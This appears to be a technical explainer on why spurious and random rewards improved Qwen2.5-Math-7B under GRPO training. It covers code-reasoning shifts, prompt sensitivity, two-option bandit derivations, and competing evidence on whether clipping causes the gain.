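Spurious rewards made code reasoning more common in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The share of answers containing Python reached about 90% within 15 steps under the format and incorrect-label rewards, and rose more gradually under random rewards, to a peak of 95.6%. Training with the correct answer key also raised the share sharply at first, but it then fell to 47% by step 150 as the model became more accurate when reasoning in words.

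More frequent Python does not by itself account for the whole gain from random rewards. If accuracy with and without Python had stayed the same while the share of Python rose to 95.6%, the overall score would have been

$$0.956\times60.9\%+0.044\times28.0\%\approx59.5\%.$$

That is a gain of about 10 points, but the model gained 21. Either its answers also improved in some other way, or the problems it switched to solving with Python were easier than the ones it already solved that way.

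### Which problems improved

Shao and colleagues grouped the 500 test problems by whether the model used Python before training and after 150 steps. The group sizes they print for the random-reward run don't add up to 500, but only one set of counts fits the percentages and totals printed beside them. The table compares the random-reward run with the run trained on the correct answer key.

| Before → after training | Correct key: problems | Correct key: change in number solved | Random: problems | Random: change in number solved |
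|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python → Python | 165 | +14 | 268 | −9 |
| Python → words | 160 | +32 | 57 | +7 |
| Words → Python | 72 | +36 | 142 | +64 |
| Words → words | 103 | +62 | 33 | +16 |
| All problems | 500 | +144 | 500 | +78 |

Training with random rewards helped only on the problems that the model had originally answered in words. The model solved 49 of these 175 problems before training and 129 afterwards. Most of this gain came from the 142 problems on which it switched to Python, where the number solved rose from 34 to 98. On the 325 problems it had originally answered in Python, it solved 198 before training and 196 afterwards.

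The model also improved on the 33 problems it answered in words both before and after training, solving 15 of them before and 31 after. These problems may suit worded solutions particularly well, since the group depends partly on how the model answered after training, but a switch to Python cannot explain the improvement on them.

Training with the correct answer key had a broader effect. Of the 325 problems that the model first answered in Python, it solved 198 before training and 244 after. The largest gain, 62 problems, came from those it answered in words both before and after training. Shao and colleagues take this gain as a sign that the model learned something from the correct key beyond using Python more often.

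Averaged over the rewards that changed how the model solved problems, the switch from words to Python accounted for 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain and 78.7% of the smaller model's. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate in words than in Python, and 93.9% of its average gain came from problems on which it switched from Python to words.

### Forcing, rewarding and forbidding Python

To test whether the correlation between Python and accuracy was causal, Shao and colleagues also changed how often the models used Python. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to open with the sentence about Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The 1.5-billion-parameter version gained 24.2 points, while the Llama models each lost more than 20.

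The forced opening sentence probably affects how well a model uses Python as well as how often. Qwen2.5-7B already used Python in 92.2% of its answers, so losing every problem it used to solve in words would have lowered its score by less than five points, but its score fell by 19.4 points. In contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher with the forced opening (64.4%) than it had on the answers in which it used Python unprompted (60.9%).

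In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to responses that contained the word "python" and 0 to all others. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python in more than 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced opening, while the other models improved little. The reward didn't depend on whether an answer was right, so the experiment is good evidence that promoting an existing habit can raise the score considerably.

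Shao and colleagues then modified three of the original rewards so that a response was rewarded only if it met the original condition and did not contain the word "python". With this change, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect-label reward raised the model's MATH-500 score as much as before, but its gains on the harder tests shrank. The correct-label reward also still improved the model. Python therefore seems essential to the gain from format rewards but not to the gain from incorrect labels.

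Banning Python helped a model that used it badly. OLMo2-7B-SFT had got worse under the format and incorrect-label rewards alone, but it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively with the ban added. A similar experiment with a coin flip would be hard to interpret, because a reward that depends on both a coin and the absence of Python is no longer random and would systematically teach the model to avoid Python.

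Less repetition may also explain part of the gain. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves more than the Llama and OLMo models do, though their Python answers often avoid this. Shao and colleagues tried a reward that gave 0 if any string occurred more than ten times in a response and 1 otherwise. It improved both Qwen2.5-Math models and did little for the others. Some of the benefit of Python may come from helping the model reach an answer before it gets stuck in a loop. Less repetition could also explain the improvement on problems that the model continued to answer in words.

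### Why incorrect labels and format rewards still carry a signal

An incorrect-label reward helps Qwen even though it penalises correct answers. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so a response that reaches one may contain mostly sound reasoning. A response must also state an answer that the grader can extract, so the reward favours finished, readable answers over unfinished ones.

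Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, six give the wrong answer that matches the label, two give the correct answer, and eight go on without stating an answer. The six rewarded rollouts each get an advantage of about +1.29 and the other ten get about −0.77. The average advantage of the eight rollouts that state an answer is then

$$\frac{6\times1.29-2\times0.77}{8}\approx+0.77,$$

while the eight that don't state one average −0.77. The update makes the two correct answers less likely, but it also makes the model more likely to finish. With its default prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave an answer that the grader could read in only 78.9% of its responses, so it had a lot to gain from finishing properly. It also had less to lose from the penalty on correct answers, because the training set contained only problems on which its most common answer was wrong.

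The format reward encourages readable answers more directly, since any filled answer box earns it. If finished answers contain Python more often than unfinished ones, both rewards also promote Python indirectly.

A coin flip favours none of these features, because it gives every rollout an expected advantage of zero. Something else must therefore explain the rise in code reasoning under random rewards. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues suggested clipping as a possible cause but left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract, they attribute the gain more firmly to clipping, which they argue strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

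The run with a one-in-a-thousand chance of reward is hard to explain this way. Clipping affects an update only if the policy has changed since it generated the rollouts. With about one reward per batch, roughly three batches in four contain at most one group with any non-zero advantages, so clipping should rarely have much effect. It could still contribute if momentum from earlier updates keeps changing the policy between rewards.

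Gupta and Joshi list two rival explanations: that Qwen had memorised parts of the benchmark, and that strong models can improve under random rewards regardless of clipping. They consider the question open, partly because the studies behind these explanations used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Placeholder text in the prompt

Shao and colleagues also raised the untrained model's score without changing its parameters, by putting a paragraph of lorem ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text, before each question. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.8% on MATH-500, 19.4 points above its score with the default prompt and two points below its score after 300 steps of training on random rewards.

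The placeholder also did better than three prompts that mention the task. Putting "Math Problem:" before each question gave 55.8%, and prompts from two earlier research projects gave 61.6% and 63.2%. Shao and colleagues note that not every irrelevant text helps, so this one may have scored higher partly because it was selected. In a post about the result, the Spurious Rewards team point out that this sensitivity to prompts makes baseline scores in different papers hard to compare.

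Easier grading explains only a small part of the effect. The share of responses with a readable answer rose from 78.9% with the default prompt to 84.1% with the placeholder, which could have added at most 5.2 points to the score. One prompt from earlier research produced readable answers 93.1% of the time but scored seven points lower than the placeholder.

The untrained model could already solve far more problems than its 49.4% score suggested, since an irrelevant paragraph was enough to make it do so. Most of the 21-point gain is therefore possible without training. Compared with the placeholder score, random rewards added about two points, which is within the range of chance, while the correct answer key added about ten.

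Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than the official Qwen releases or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested. They argue that fixing the prompt, answer extraction, sampling temperature or response length limit could produce much of the reported improvement. They acknowledge that some of their comparisons are not entirely fair, because the official Qwen scores come from prompts that include worked examples.

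Shao and colleagues now describe their result in similar terms. In the revised abstract, they write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", and in their summary for ICML, they recommend running spurious rewards as a control when testing new training methods.

But the placeholder result does not explain how random rewards improved the model. The training runs in the main comparison used the default prompt throughout, and the model's score with that prompt rose by 21 points. Training and prompting may bring out the same behaviour. When Shao and colleagues trained the model separately with the default prompt, "Math Problem:" and a prompt from earlier research, the runs began at different scores but reached similar ones.

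## A choice between two options that pay the same

The effect of coin-flip rewards on a policy that only chooses between two options can be calculated exactly, while a language model is too complicated for anyone to do this by hand. The policy has no pretraining, so it has no Python skills or memorized benchmark questions to draw on, and any change must come from the coin flips or the training algorithm.

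### One update, worked by hand

Suppose a policy picks option A with probability 0.8 and option B with probability 0.2. The trainer draws two rollouts and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether its reward is 1 or 0.

| Rollouts | Coins | Chance | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A or both B | Any | 68% | None |
| One of each | Equal | 16% | None |
| One of each | Only A wins | 8% | Moves towards A |
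| One of each | Only B wins | 8% | Moves towards B |

If the coin flips match, both advantages are zero. If they differ but both rollouts chose the same option, the update pushes that option up and down by equal amounts, which cancel. The policy therefore moves only when both the flips and the choices differ, which happens in 16% of draws. Half of these moves are towards A and half towards B.

The size of a move is easiest to state in log-odds. The log-odds of A are $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability, so 0.8 corresponds to $\ln 4\approx1.386$. The slope of $\ln p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, and the slope of $\ln(1-p)$ is $-p$. When only A wins, its advantage is +1 and B's is −1, so the gradient is

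$$g=\tfrac12\big[(+1)(1-p)+(-1)(-p)\big]=\tfrac12.$$

When only B wins, the gradient is −½. The probability $p$ has cancelled out, so with a learning rate of 1 every move is a step of 0.5 in log-odds. (Real learning rates are far smaller.) If the probability of A is 0.8, a step towards A raises it to 0.868 and a step towards B lowers it to 0.708. The two steps are equally likely, so the average change in log-odds is zero.

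### Why separate runs end in different places

After four moves there are 16 equally likely sequences of steps, and they leave the policy in five different places:

| Moves towards A | Sequences | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.916 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.595 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.351 |

Ten of the 16 sequences end away from 0.8, although no step favoured either option. Each coin flip is independent of the earlier ones, so later flips don't tend to reverse a lucky streak. After $n$ moves, the typical distance from the start is $0.5\sqrt n$ in log-odds. For 100 moves that is 5 units, which takes the policy from 0.8 to either 0.998 or 0.026.

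Moves also become rare near the ends. At 0.998, nearly every pair of rollouts is two As, and the policy moves only about once in 600 draws, so a run that reaches that point usually stays near it for a long time. Someone who saw only that run could easily conclude that training had taught the policy to prefer A.

Larger groups reduce the noise but don't remove it. At 0.8, the root-mean-square change per update is 0.2 in log-odds with two rollouts and 0.1 with sixteen. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no effect on survival becomes more or less common because each generation is a finite sample of the last. They also show that when the reward is uninformative, a KL penalty moves the policy back towards the reference copy on average. They set this penalty to zero in their experiment.

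A and B get the same reward from the coins, but they may score differently on a test. For example, A could be answering in Python and B answering in words. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially uses Python in 65% of its answers, with an accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 28.0% in words. If those accuracies stay fixed, one toy step towards Python raises the overall score from 49.4% to 52.8%, and one step towards words lowers it to 45.4%.

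The average probability and average entropy change slightly even though the average log-odds do not. The curve that converts log-odds into probability flattens near 1, so a step up from 0.8 gains less than a step down loses. The two steps lead to 0.868 and 0.708, which average 0.788. For entropy, Chen and colleagues point out that a common first-order formula predicts no change under random rewards, but leaves out higher-order terms. The effect of these terms is easy to see in the toy problem. A policy at 0.5 has the highest possible entropy, 0.693, so a step either way lowers it, to 0.663. For small steps, the expected entropy falls when $p$ is between about 0.176 and 0.824 and rises outside that range. Noise alone can therefore push an undecided policy toward one option, but which option is unpredictable.

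### From a coin flip to an informative checker

The same example shows what a partly informative reward adds. Suppose A is correct and B is wrong, and write TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates. When the pair contains one of each, the chance that only A wins minus the chance that only B wins is

$$\text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR})-\text{FPR}(1-\text{TPR})=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=J.$$

The log-odds then change by $0.16J$ per draw on average, which is 0.16 towards A for a perfect checker and zero for a coin flip.

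Rad and colleagues extend this calculation to larger groups and many options. They treat a prompt as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which the policy repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options with uncertain payouts. Each option stands for a recurring way of answering the prompt, such as a standard solution method or a common mistake. With one good and one bad option, the probability $b$ of a bad answer changes at the rate

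$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(b)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The factor $b(1-b)$ appears twice for different reasons. It appears once because the policy learns only by comparing good answers with bad ones, and a group seldom contains both if either is rare. It appears again because a given step in log-odds changes a probability less when that probability is close to 0 or 1.

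The sign of $J$ determines which way the policy moves, since the other factors are never negative:

- If $J>0$, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero. An imperfect checker slows this down but doesn't change where it leads.
- If $J=0$, the rate is zero at every value of $b$, so no mixture of good and bad answers is favoured over another.
- If $J<0$, the share of bad answers grows towards one.

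The equation describes average movement when updates are small. At $J=0$ this average is zero, so only the random walk remains. The same is true of each option separately when there are several good options and several bad ones. In this model, random rewards therefore do not systematically favour Python over words, or words over Python.

With an informative checker ($J>0$) and several correct methods, by contrast, the method that starts out most common eventually displaces the others in this model, because the policy samples it more often and so training reinforces it more often. This can happen without clipping.

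### An experiment at the boundary

Rad and colleagues tested the three regimes on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model. They trained it using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt on 10,239 problems and measured pass@1 on 594 others, where the untrained model scored 12.8%. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random to produce a chosen $J$. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run.

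| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Average score after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

At $J=0$ the reward was a fair coin flip, and the average score rose by 0.6 points, or between three and four problems out of 594, which is consistent with no systematic effect. However, an average over five runs is a weak test of the random walk, because gains in some runs could offset losses in others. The coin flip also changed the average score far less than it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the model, the task and the number of rollouts per prompt all differed.

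In the two settings with $J=0.3$, the kind of error mattered as well as the amount. The model learned more from a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs than from one that accepted 70% of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas favour the second checker, which never rejects a correct program. Conditions at the start of training fit the result better. With eight rollouts on a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, the average advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by about 0.75 with the first checker and 0.60 with the second.

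The equation predicts the direction of the result at $J=-0.1$ but not its size. Such a weakly misleading reward should change accuracy several times more slowly than one with $J=0.3$, but the model lost nearly all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer programs that run into the length limit. The training software gives unfinished answers a reward of 0, which could push $J$ lower still. The same rule could affect the coin-flip runs, because their reward would no longer be random for unfinished answers.

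These runs used clipping. Rad and colleagues show that if the updates are small compared with the clipping range, clipping affects the average movement only through terms of order $\eta^2$, which are negligible next to the main term. But under random rewards $J=0$ and the main term is zero, so any average movement must come from these smaller terms, and clipping is one source of them.

### How clipping breaks the symmetry

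The appendix to *Spurious Rewards* derives this push. Take one token in a rollout with advantage $A$, and let $\rho$ be its probability ratio. Clipping removes upward pressure above $1+\varepsilon$ and downward pressure below $1-\varepsilon$, which gives four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | Gradient | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below $1+\varepsilon$ | $A\nabla\rho$ | Raises the token's probability |
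| Positive | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | 0 | None |
| Negative | Above $1-\varepsilon$ | $A\nabla\rho$ | Lowers the token's probability |
| Negative | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | 0 | None |

Now average over the coins. A random advantage has mean zero, so its positive and negative parts have the same average size, which Shao and colleagues call $\mu$:

$$\mu=\Pr(A>0)\,\mathbb{E}[A\mid A>0]=-\Pr(A<0)\,\mathbb{E}[A\mid A<0].$$

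For fair coins, $\mu$ is 0.25 with two rollouts and about 0.48 with sixteen. The average gradient for the token is

$$\begin{cases}+\mu\nabla\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon,\\[2pt] -\mu\nabla\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

Inside the range, upward and downward pushes on the token's probability cancel on average, as before. Above the range, a lucky coin flip no longer raises the probability but an unlucky one still lowers it, so the average push is downward. Below the range, the average push is upward. Both pushes move the probability back towards its old value.

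This formula alone doesn't explain why clipping would strengthen a model's habits, because a pull towards the old policy from both sides would only slow the random walk. The rest of Shao and colleagues' argument depends on the width of the range, which is proportional to the token's old probability. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never stops this token from rising. For a token that starts at 0.02, clipping stops the upward pressure at 0.024.

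Both limits are a 20% change, so it is not obvious that the rare token will reach its limit sooner. Converting them into log-odds makes the difference clear:

| Old probability | Allowed range | Log-odds rise needed to reach the top | Log-odds fall needed to reach the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 to 1.02 | Impossible | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 1.79 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
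| 0.02 | 0.016 to 0.024 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

A rare token leaves its clipping range after a much smaller shift than a common token does. It also takes a slightly smaller shift to reach the top of that range than the bottom, so clipping tends to undo its gains sooner than its losses.

The two-option policy shows how this turns into a preference. Suppose the trainer draws two pairs of rollouts when A has probability $p=0.8$, then makes one update on each pair with a learning rate of 0.5. If the first update moves the policy by 0.25 in log-odds towards B, B's probability rises to 0.243, just above its upper clipping limit of 0.24. Clipping then blocks upward pushes on B from the second pair but not downward ones, so the second update moves the policy towards A by an average of 0.023 in log-odds. If the first update instead moves the policy the same distance towards A, B's probability falls to 0.163,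 still above its lower limit of 0.16. Clipping then has no effect, and the average second update is zero. The two first moves are equally likely, but on average the trainer partly reverses only the one towards B, the rarer option.

With a learning rate of 1, the first move is 0.5, which takes B outside its range in either direction. Clipping then pushes back by an average of 0.052 towards A after a move towards B, and 0.029 towards B after a move towards A, so the net effect still favours A, the likelier option. These pushes are small compared with the random steps, but they accumulate over many updates.

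The upper limit lowers entropy by stopping the rare option's probability from growing, while the lower limit raises entropy by protecting that probability from shrinking. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion through a more general analysis, which also uses random rewards to isolate the effect of clipping. It compares two simplified versions of GRPO's update rule, and the results differ slightly but agree on the direction of each effect.

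### Why clipping needs several updates per batch

Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, so it never has an effect if the trainer samples new rollouts after each update. The average gradient under coin-flip rewards is then zero.

Shao and colleagues used each rollout only once, but they made eight updates per batch, so the last update came after the policy had already changed seven times. Updates on earlier rollouts could therefore have pushed the probabilities of some tokens in the unused rollouts outside their clipping ranges. Whether this happened depends on the size of the updates. In the two-option example, a first move of 0.2 in log-odds is too small to trigger clipping in either direction.

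The derivation also assumes that a rollout's advantage is unrelated to how far its tokens' probabilities have already moved. This is reasonable when each rollout is used once, because the earlier movement came mostly from other prompts, whose rewards were decided by separate coin flips. If a trainer used the same rollouts twice, the first pass would already have raised the probabilities of tokens in the lucky rollouts and lowered those in the unlucky ones. On the second pass, the upward and downward pushes would not cancel exactly, even inside the range, and the formula would need a correction.

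### GRPO and REINFORCE on a two-armed bandit

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues ran this kind of test in a 2025 research note. They built a two-option bandit with equal average rewards and trained policies on it with GRPO and with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. REINFORCE follows an unbiased estimate of how the expected reward changes with the policy, and it has no clipping. In this bandit the expected reward is the same for every policy, so an unbiased method should not favor either option.

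REINFORCE behaved as expected. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the policy was more likely to choose at the start, the direction the clipping argument predicts. Oertell and colleagues note the similarity to the appendix of *Spurious Rewards*. The bandit contains no language or mathematics, so the preference can't depend on anything peculiar to Qwen.

The comparison doesn't by itself prove that clipping caused the preference, because GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Oertell and colleagues say that both clipping and this normalisation can make such algorithms depart from the true gradient. But if the two options have the same distribution of payouts, normalisation can't have caused the preference, because each rollout's advantage still averages zero after the division, whichever option it chose. With two rollouts, the normalised advantages are the same as in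 a common version of REINFORCE, which subtracts the other rollout's reward. Both methods give +1 and −1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match.

A bias toward the likelier option raises a model's score only if that option is also more accurate, as Python was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but apparently not for OLMo2-7B-SFT. Shao and colleagues use this difference to explain why random rewards helped one model and not the other. Whether the bias is strong enough to produce Qwen's gain depends on what happens when clipping is switched off.

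## Random-reward training with clipping switched on and off

Three research groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards to find out where the gain comes from, and their results disagree. Shao and colleagues found a consistent gain with clipping and none on average without it. Oertell and colleagues found that GRPO raised the score on one random seed and lowered it on another, while two algorithms that don't clip left it flat. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, so runs with different seeds get different rollouts and random rewards.) In December 2025, Chen and colleagues reported gains without clipping and some declines with it.

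### Three ways of removing clipping

Shao and colleagues disabled clipping most directly by deleting the clipping rule from the training code while still making eight updates per batch. In two other versions, the trainer made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. One used all 1,024 rollouts in a single update. The other sampled rollouts for eight problems at a time instead of 64, which gave 128 rollouts, enough for one update of the usual size.

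The run with clipping gained about 21 points on MATH-500 and used Python more often. The runs without it did not show the same changes over 650 steps. Shao and colleagues then repeated each version with several seeds. The clipped runs improved consistently, while the unclipped runs showed no meaningful gain on average. Among the unclipped runs, the one-update versions scored within a narrow range, but the runs with the clipping rule deleted varied widely, and some reached high scores.

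The one-update versions are weak evidence that clipping matters, because they change more than clipping. As Shao and colleagues acknowledge, they make an eighth as many updates over the same number of training steps. If each update is a random step of the same size, the policy moves about 35% as far, since distance grows with the square root of the number of updates. These versions also use 1,024 rollouts per update, which averages out more of the noise in each update. They could therefore give flat scores even if noise, not clipping, caused Qwen's gain. Deleting the clipping rule is the cleaner test, and some runs still improved without it.

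Shao and colleagues also tracked the average probability that the policy assigned to the tokens in its own rollouts. It rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. This fits their derivation, in which clipping favours whatever the model already tends to write. They suggest that the unclipped runs improved by chance, because groups of only 16 rollouts make the updates noisy and the noise sometimes reinforces a useful habit. They acknowledge that factors other than clipping may contribute.

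### Algorithms that follow the true gradient

When rewards are coin flips, the true gradient of expected reward is zero, so Oertell and colleagues expected the training curve averaged over seeds to be flat. They tested four algorithms against this expectation.

The first, RLOO, is a version of REINFORCE that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group:

$$g=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

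With independent coins, the bracket averages zero for every rollout.

The second, REBEL, treats the update as a regression problem. It takes two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and looks for parameters that make the change in their relative log-probability match the difference in their rewards:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac1\eta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}\right)-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\right)^2\right].$$

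If the rewards are coin flips, their difference averages zero, so with unlimited data the best fit is to leave the policy alone.

The other two were GRPO and PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO's clipping rule comes from. Oertell and colleagues call both methods heuristic because they rely on clipping and normalisation.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on problems from the MATH dataset, RLOO and REBEL improved its score if rewards were given for correct answers and left it flat if rewards were random. PPO and GRPO changed the score considerably under random rewards, and with GRPO, whether it rose or fell depended on the random seed.

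Oertell and colleagues blame the heuristics. But a steady push towards Python should have raised the score on every seed, so opposite results on two seeds look more like large random movements than a clipping bias in one direction. Step size may explain part of the difference between the algorithms. If eight of 16 rollouts receive a reward, GRPO gives each rewarded rollout an advantage of 1, while RLOO gives it $1-7/15\approx0.53$. Unless the optimiser rescales the gradient, RLOO's random steps are then about half as long as GRPO's.

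An unbiased gradient also doesn't keep a single run flat, as the two-option example showed. If RLOO stayed flat on individual seeds, its noise must have been small in these experiments.

### Runs that improved without clipping

Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the main experiment using Shao and colleagues' settings. They did several independent runs with clipping and several without. The runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping got worse.

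Chen and colleagues then narrowed the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.15 and to 0.1, with six runs at each setting. Some runs failed to improve, but at every setting the successful ones ended at around 70% on MATH-500. Stricter clipping tended to make the successful runs' results more alike. When they cut the group size from 16 to 8, most runs still improved, though less steadily.

The common endpoint of about 70% is close to the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached with random rewards and to the 68.8% that the untrained model scored with placeholder text in its prompt. The endpoint therefore seems to depend on what the model could already do, though clipping might still affect how often a run reaches it.

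A handful of runs cannot measure that effect well. If each run were equally likely to rise or fall, three runs would all rise one time in eight. The unclipped gains are good evidence that Qwen can improve without clipping, but clipping may still make improvement more likely.

Noise alone doesn't fully explain the results either. Coin-flip rewards don't push the model in any particular direction on average, so without clipping one might expect accuracy to fall about as often as it rises. In Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs, it apparently rose more often than it fell. Because accuracy is a curved function of the parameters, random steps could improve this particular model on average. The result could also be luck, given the small number of runs.

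Shao and colleagues still attribute the gain to clipping. They did so in a revised abstract that appeared two months after Chen and colleagues argued against that explanation, and their ICML summary again points to a bias in GRPO.

### How the experiments differ

Some of the disagreement may come from the training setups:

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
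| Training problems | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Result with clipping | Consistent gain | GRPO up on one seed, down on another | Some runs up, some down |
| Result without clipping | No average gain, but some seeds up | RLOO and REBEL flat | Often up |

Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell and colleagues also limited rollouts to 1,024 tokens, a quarter of the model's context window. Such a limit can cut off long answers and lose the model points, so a random change in answer length could move the score a lot. The smaller batch makes each update noisier, while the lower learning rate reduces the size of the update.

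Chen and colleagues observed active clipping, so their clipped runs, like Shao's, must have made more than one update per batch.

The difference between Shao's and Chen's clipped runs is harder to explain, since the two groups used nearly the same settings. Chen and colleagues point to the prompt. Theirs, the default in the training framework verl, tells the model to put its final answer in a box, and they state that Shao and colleagues left this instruction out. But the 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* lists the same instruction in the default Qwen prompt, so the prompts may have differed less than Chen and colleagues suggest.

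Even a small difference in wording could affect the result of training, because the untrained model's score depends heavily on the prompt. If a prompt already brings out the model's better habits, training has less room to raise the score and more room to lower it. To separate the effects of the prompt and clipping, someone would have to run both prompts with and without clipping in the same framework, using enough seeds to compare success rates.

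### A bound on the size of the clipping term

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that clipping is too weak to explain the gain. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping was active on about 0.1% of tokens on average, or about four tokens in a rollout of 4,096, and never on more than 0.2%.

For a rollout with advantage $A$, they split the training objective into a raw term, which is what the objective would be without clipping, and a correction for tokens whose probability ratio $\rho_t$ has passed the upper limit:

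$$N=\sum_t\rho_tA,\qquad C=\sum_{t:\,\rho_t>1+\varepsilon}(1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)\,A.$$

They prove that the average size of $N$ can't fall below a certain value and that the average size of $C$ can't rise above another. Both limits depend on the learning rate and on the probability of the rarest token. The limit on $C$ also depends on the rollout length, the group size and the share of tokens that clipping affects. With Chen and colleagues' settings, the raw term comes to at least 0.94 per token and the correction to at most 0.055, so

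$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|N|}{\mathbb{E}|C|}\geq17.15.$$

They conclude that clipping does not provide a meaningful learning signal.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the bound, which compares absolute sizes and ignores direction. The raw term is large because each coin flip makes the advantage clearly positive or clearly negative, but its effects on the model cancel on average, whereas the effect of clipping does not. Training also follows the objective's gradient rather than its value, and on a token where clipping acts, it removes the whole gradient even if it changes the objective's value only slightly.

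Whether a solution uses Python may depend on what the model writes at one or two positions, such as the start of a code block. If clipping acts there, it could change the model's habits substantially even at a rate of 0.1%.

### How a small bias could add up

None of the three papers makes the following argument, which tests the bound with a simple random walk. Suppose each update moves the policy by one unit towards Python or towards words, with equal probability, and clipping adds a constant push of 1/17 of a unit towards Python. After $n$ updates, the typical random distance is $\sqrt n$ units, while the accumulated push is $n/17$. The two are equal when

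$$\sqrt n=\frac{n}{17},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=17^2=289.$$

With eight updates per step, this takes about 36 steps. After 300 steps, or 2,400 updates, the accumulated push is 141 units and the typical random distance is 49. Almost every run would then be closer to Python than when it started.

The true push could be much weaker. Chen and colleagues prove only that the raw term is at least 17 times as large as the correction, and only part of the correction may point in a consistent direction. With a push of 1/100 of a unit per update, the accumulated push after 2,400 updates is 24 units, about half the random distance. Roughly 69% of runs would move towards Python and 31% towards words. In small experiments, one group could easily find a consistent bias while another found none.

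The example is much simpler than real training, where updates vary in size and change many habits at once, but it shows why a ratio of 17 can't settle the question. The declines in Chen and colleagues' clipped runs are better evidence than the bound, because a consistent push strong enough to dominate the noise would have prevented most of them.

### What clipping does to entropy

Shao's and Chen's groups agree that clipping makes the policy more concentrated. Under random rewards, Chen's group observed that the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

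Interconnects links the random-reward results to an earlier observation by the developers of DAPO, another training recipe. They noticed that rollouts for the same problem became nearly identical during training, attributed this to the upper clipping limit, and proposed raising it.

To explain the rise without clipping, Chen and colleagues calculate the average effect of one small random update on the entropy of a policy that chooses one token from a vocabulary of $|V|$. For a learning rate $\eta$,

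$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mathcal{H}]\approx-c\,\eta^2\,\Phi(\pi),$$

$$\Phi(\pi)=|V|-1+\sum_a\ln\pi(a)-|V|\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a),$$

where $c$ is a positive number that depends on the group size. The sign of $\Phi$ depends on how unevenly the policy spreads its probability. For two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the formula becomes

$$\Phi=1-(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This formula gives the limits of 0.176 and 0.824 in the two-option problem. On average, entropy falls between these limits and rises outside them. A policy that is already very concentrated has more room to spread out than to concentrate further.

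To check which case applies to Qwen, Chen and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training problems and estimated $\Phi$ for each problem. $\Phi$ was negative for 358 of them, which is consistent with the rise in entropy they saw without clipping.

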